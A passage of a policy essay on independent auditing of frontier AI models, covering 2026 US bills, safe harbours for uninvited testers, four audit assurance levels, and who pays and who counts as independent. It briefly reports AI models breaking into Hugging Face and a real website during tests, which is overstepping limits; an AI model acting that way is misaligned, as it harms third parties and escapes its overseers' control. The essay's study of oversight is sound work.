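Congress has moved quickly from general ideas to detailed proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined mandatory third-party audits with limits on state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and would have set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support.

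*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated in October. It takes the draft's terms from Politico's reporting, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

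| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
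| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The SAFE AI Act would change outside access the most. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This would cover the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law would also give evaluators their access, so a company couldn't reduce it after an unwelcome finding.

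The bill's drawback is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. The government would also need to hire many skilled evaluators from a small field.

Anthropic's draft drew heavy criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. But one useful term would require evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kind in the table to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI have no such public duty, and Transluce can escalate its concerns only to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

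Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appears to go further than his company's draft. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside frontier companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This would give evaluators far longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. He opposes a general pause.

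### Do these rules favour incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. The worry is that large developers can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business.

A fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, 0.2% for one with $500 million, and next to nothing for the largest developers. Lawmakers can ease the burden on small companies by exempting them. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft would have applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its requirements to a developer's size.

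Exemptions answer only part of the objection. Requiring approval before release could hurt a start-up with one product much more than a company with ten, because the start-up has nothing else to sell while it waits. Established developers can also shape the technical standards that everyone must meet, as companies in the driving industry have done. A rule that requires outside access is harder to abuse in this way than one that prescribes a particular safety method, because a small developer can open its files without copying Anthropic's or OpenAI's procedures. Amodei's waiting period would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, giving competitors a chance to catch up.

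### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Researchers can test a public model without asking the developer, but they may lose their accounts if they try to get past its safeguards, which terms of use often forbid. In the United States, they may also worry about laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect those people's accounts, for example by having an independent body approve researchers in advance or review suspensions. The second promise matters because a company can stop most research by closing an account, without going to court.

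Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the researchers thought its scope was still unclear. Anthropic and Meta also had legal protections for some research in 2024, but each reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith, which makes the protection hard to trust for a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

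The EU's Code contains a stronger promise. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This clause protects evaluators who receive access under the Code, so a researcher the developer turned down may still have no protection. No frontier developer appears to have fully adopted both parts of the 2024 proposal.

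Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers and developers create safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay for it. In the August accident, an AI model in Irregular's badly configured test broke into a real website. If the law had protected everyone who tests AI in good faith, the website's owner might have had nobody to claim against. A narrower rule could protect testers from the developer whose system they are testing, while leaving them liable to everyone else.

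### Four levels of assurance

Neither a legal right of access nor a safe harbour determines how thorough an audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Each level includes the access of the one below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
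|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its reasoning and output probabilities, and some documents about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to several systems, samples of training logs, complete safety cases, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
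| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, the training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

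The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of tests through an API produced no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy work or selective reporting, but a company that set out to deceive them could still succeed. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 assumes the company has large resources and cheats whenever it can. It would suit an arms-control treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

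Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single model. They describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the whole:

- The company has other models, such as internal ones with fewer restrictions, that the auditor never saw.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or its instructions to the model after the audit.
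- Components that are safe on their own become dangerous in combination, as with OpenPilot's vision and planning software in bright sunlight.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that hold the model's weights are not.

Under this scheme, the best outside assessments of 2025 reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to do so. Most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary customer.

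The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 go beyond AAL-1 in some respects. METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools, and Apollo's terms at OpenAI include training data and monitoring records. But Transluce's six-week assessment is much shorter than the months AAL-2 requires, and Apollo has complained of getting less than agreed. METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest to AAL-2, although its first report covered how much AI speeds up research there, not the whole company. None of these arrangements is close to AAL-3, because the developer still decides what is off limits.

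Brundage and several co-authors have an interest in the scheme they propose. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing and develops standards for it, and the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. The group describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its dates for the higher levels look optimistic. The levels are still useful, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a three-week test to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors. They want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

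### What happens when the client pays

Frontier developers can easily afford audits. AAL-2 audits of all six companies in the December agreement would cost about $6 million at the estimated minimum, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest in evaluation. It is less clear whether an auditor paid by a developer can still give that developer a harsh verdict.

Brundage and colleagues use the energy company Enron to illustrate the danger of auditors getting most of their income from a few large clients. Enron's financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

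Credit rating provides a better test. In the early 1970s Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while S&P charged investors until 1974, when it began charging companies too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. The increase was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where one would expect an agency to be most tempted to inflate its ratings.

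The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories over two years. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

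The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. AI evaluators also face closer public attention than factory inspectors in Gujarat, and a firm with a good reputation has more to lose from a false report. But both studies suggest that Anthropic's draft bill sets too weak a condition by letting developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes the same client will hire them next year.

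### Other sources of money

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | The money is available now and grows with the amount of testing | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Philanthropic donors | The evaluator has no commercial client to please | There are few large donors, and they often have strong views about AI |
| Government | It can fund tests that no customer would buy | Budgets change with governments, and public salaries are low for this work |
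| All developers, through a levy | Developers pay without choosing their evaluator | It needs a law and a trusted body to distribute the money |
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | They may refuse to cover the largest risks |

A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Each developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and an independent body would assign the evaluators and pay them. The United States has a partial precedent. Listed companies there must pay a fee that funds the board overseeing their auditors, but they still pay the auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the developer to pay evaluators only at AAL-3 and above. For AAL-2 they rely on weaker protections, such as limits on how much an evaluator can depend on one client and waiting periods for staff who move between evaluators and developers. The Gujarat results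 are a reason to stop developers from both choosing and paying their evaluators below AAL-3 too, since a levy would cost little.

Whoever distributes the money would become powerful, and developers would surely try to influence the appointments. Random assignment would help, but few organisations can test for biological risks or deception, so in some fields there might be only two or three to draw from.

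Insurers could support outside testing without a new law. Brundage and colleagues describe a proposed underwriting standard that would give businesses better terms for using audited models. Developers would then have a commercial reason to seek audits, because their customers' insurance would cost less. But some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to pay anyone to measure those risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require AI companies that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Even then, insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses. No insurer could pay for a disaster caused by an engineered virus, so none would have much reason to investigate that risk thoroughly.

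METR relies on donations instead of developers' money, which protects it from financial pressure by developers. It has still drawn criticism because many donors to AI safety work are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes risks from AI.

### The dispute over who is independent

In September 2026, as companies looked for evaluators to place inside their offices, critics objected to some METR staff's close ties to effective altruism and to the developers whose models they would assess (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is married to one of the outsiders who led the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. Some White House officials and AI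 executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. That answers the charge of a financial conflict. A personal connection like this mainly needs to be disclosed, so that readers can take it into account, and the same rule should apply to every evaluator.

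The two complaints about METR also imply opposite biases. People who distrust effective altruism generally expect its members to exaggerate the dangers of AI, while an evaluator close to a developer would be tempted to play them down. METR has published findings that fit neither suspicion very well. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement, and it criticised Anthropic for not supporting its own claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A few reports can't prove that METR is impartial, but they are better evidence of whether it is than its employees' friendships or beliefs.

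Excluding everyone with such ties would also shut out useful expertise. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees of frontier companies are well placed to judge what models can do. A waiting period before someone assesses a former employer seems more sensible than a ban. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for people who leave AI companies to become assessors and for assessors who leave to join AI companies.

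The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and has few obvious links to effective altruism, but it depends on those clients' business. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and miss things such as how often a model writes insecure code. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Developers have the skills to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but most developers would be least willing to show their weights to a competitor. The science is also unsettled, as Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so even an evaluator with no conflicts could reach a wrong conclusion.

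Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they can work largely in secret. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, in which companies already seek approval before releasing advanced models. When approval is informal, outsiders may not learn what the government tested, what it found or why it allowed a release. A government is also a large customer for AI, including for defence, so it may want powerful models released quickly. A government testing agency would not count as an independent evaluator in the strict sense.

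Giving government testers more access wouldn't necessarily give the public more information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would make testing agreements more transparent by letting federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on how far AI is automating AI research. The government might have good security reasons to keep some of those figures secret. Brundage and colleagues prefer a system in which private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls all the oversight. The supervisor would get the full report and everyone else would get a summary, which the auditor could publish even if the government preferred not to draw attention to a model it had already approved.
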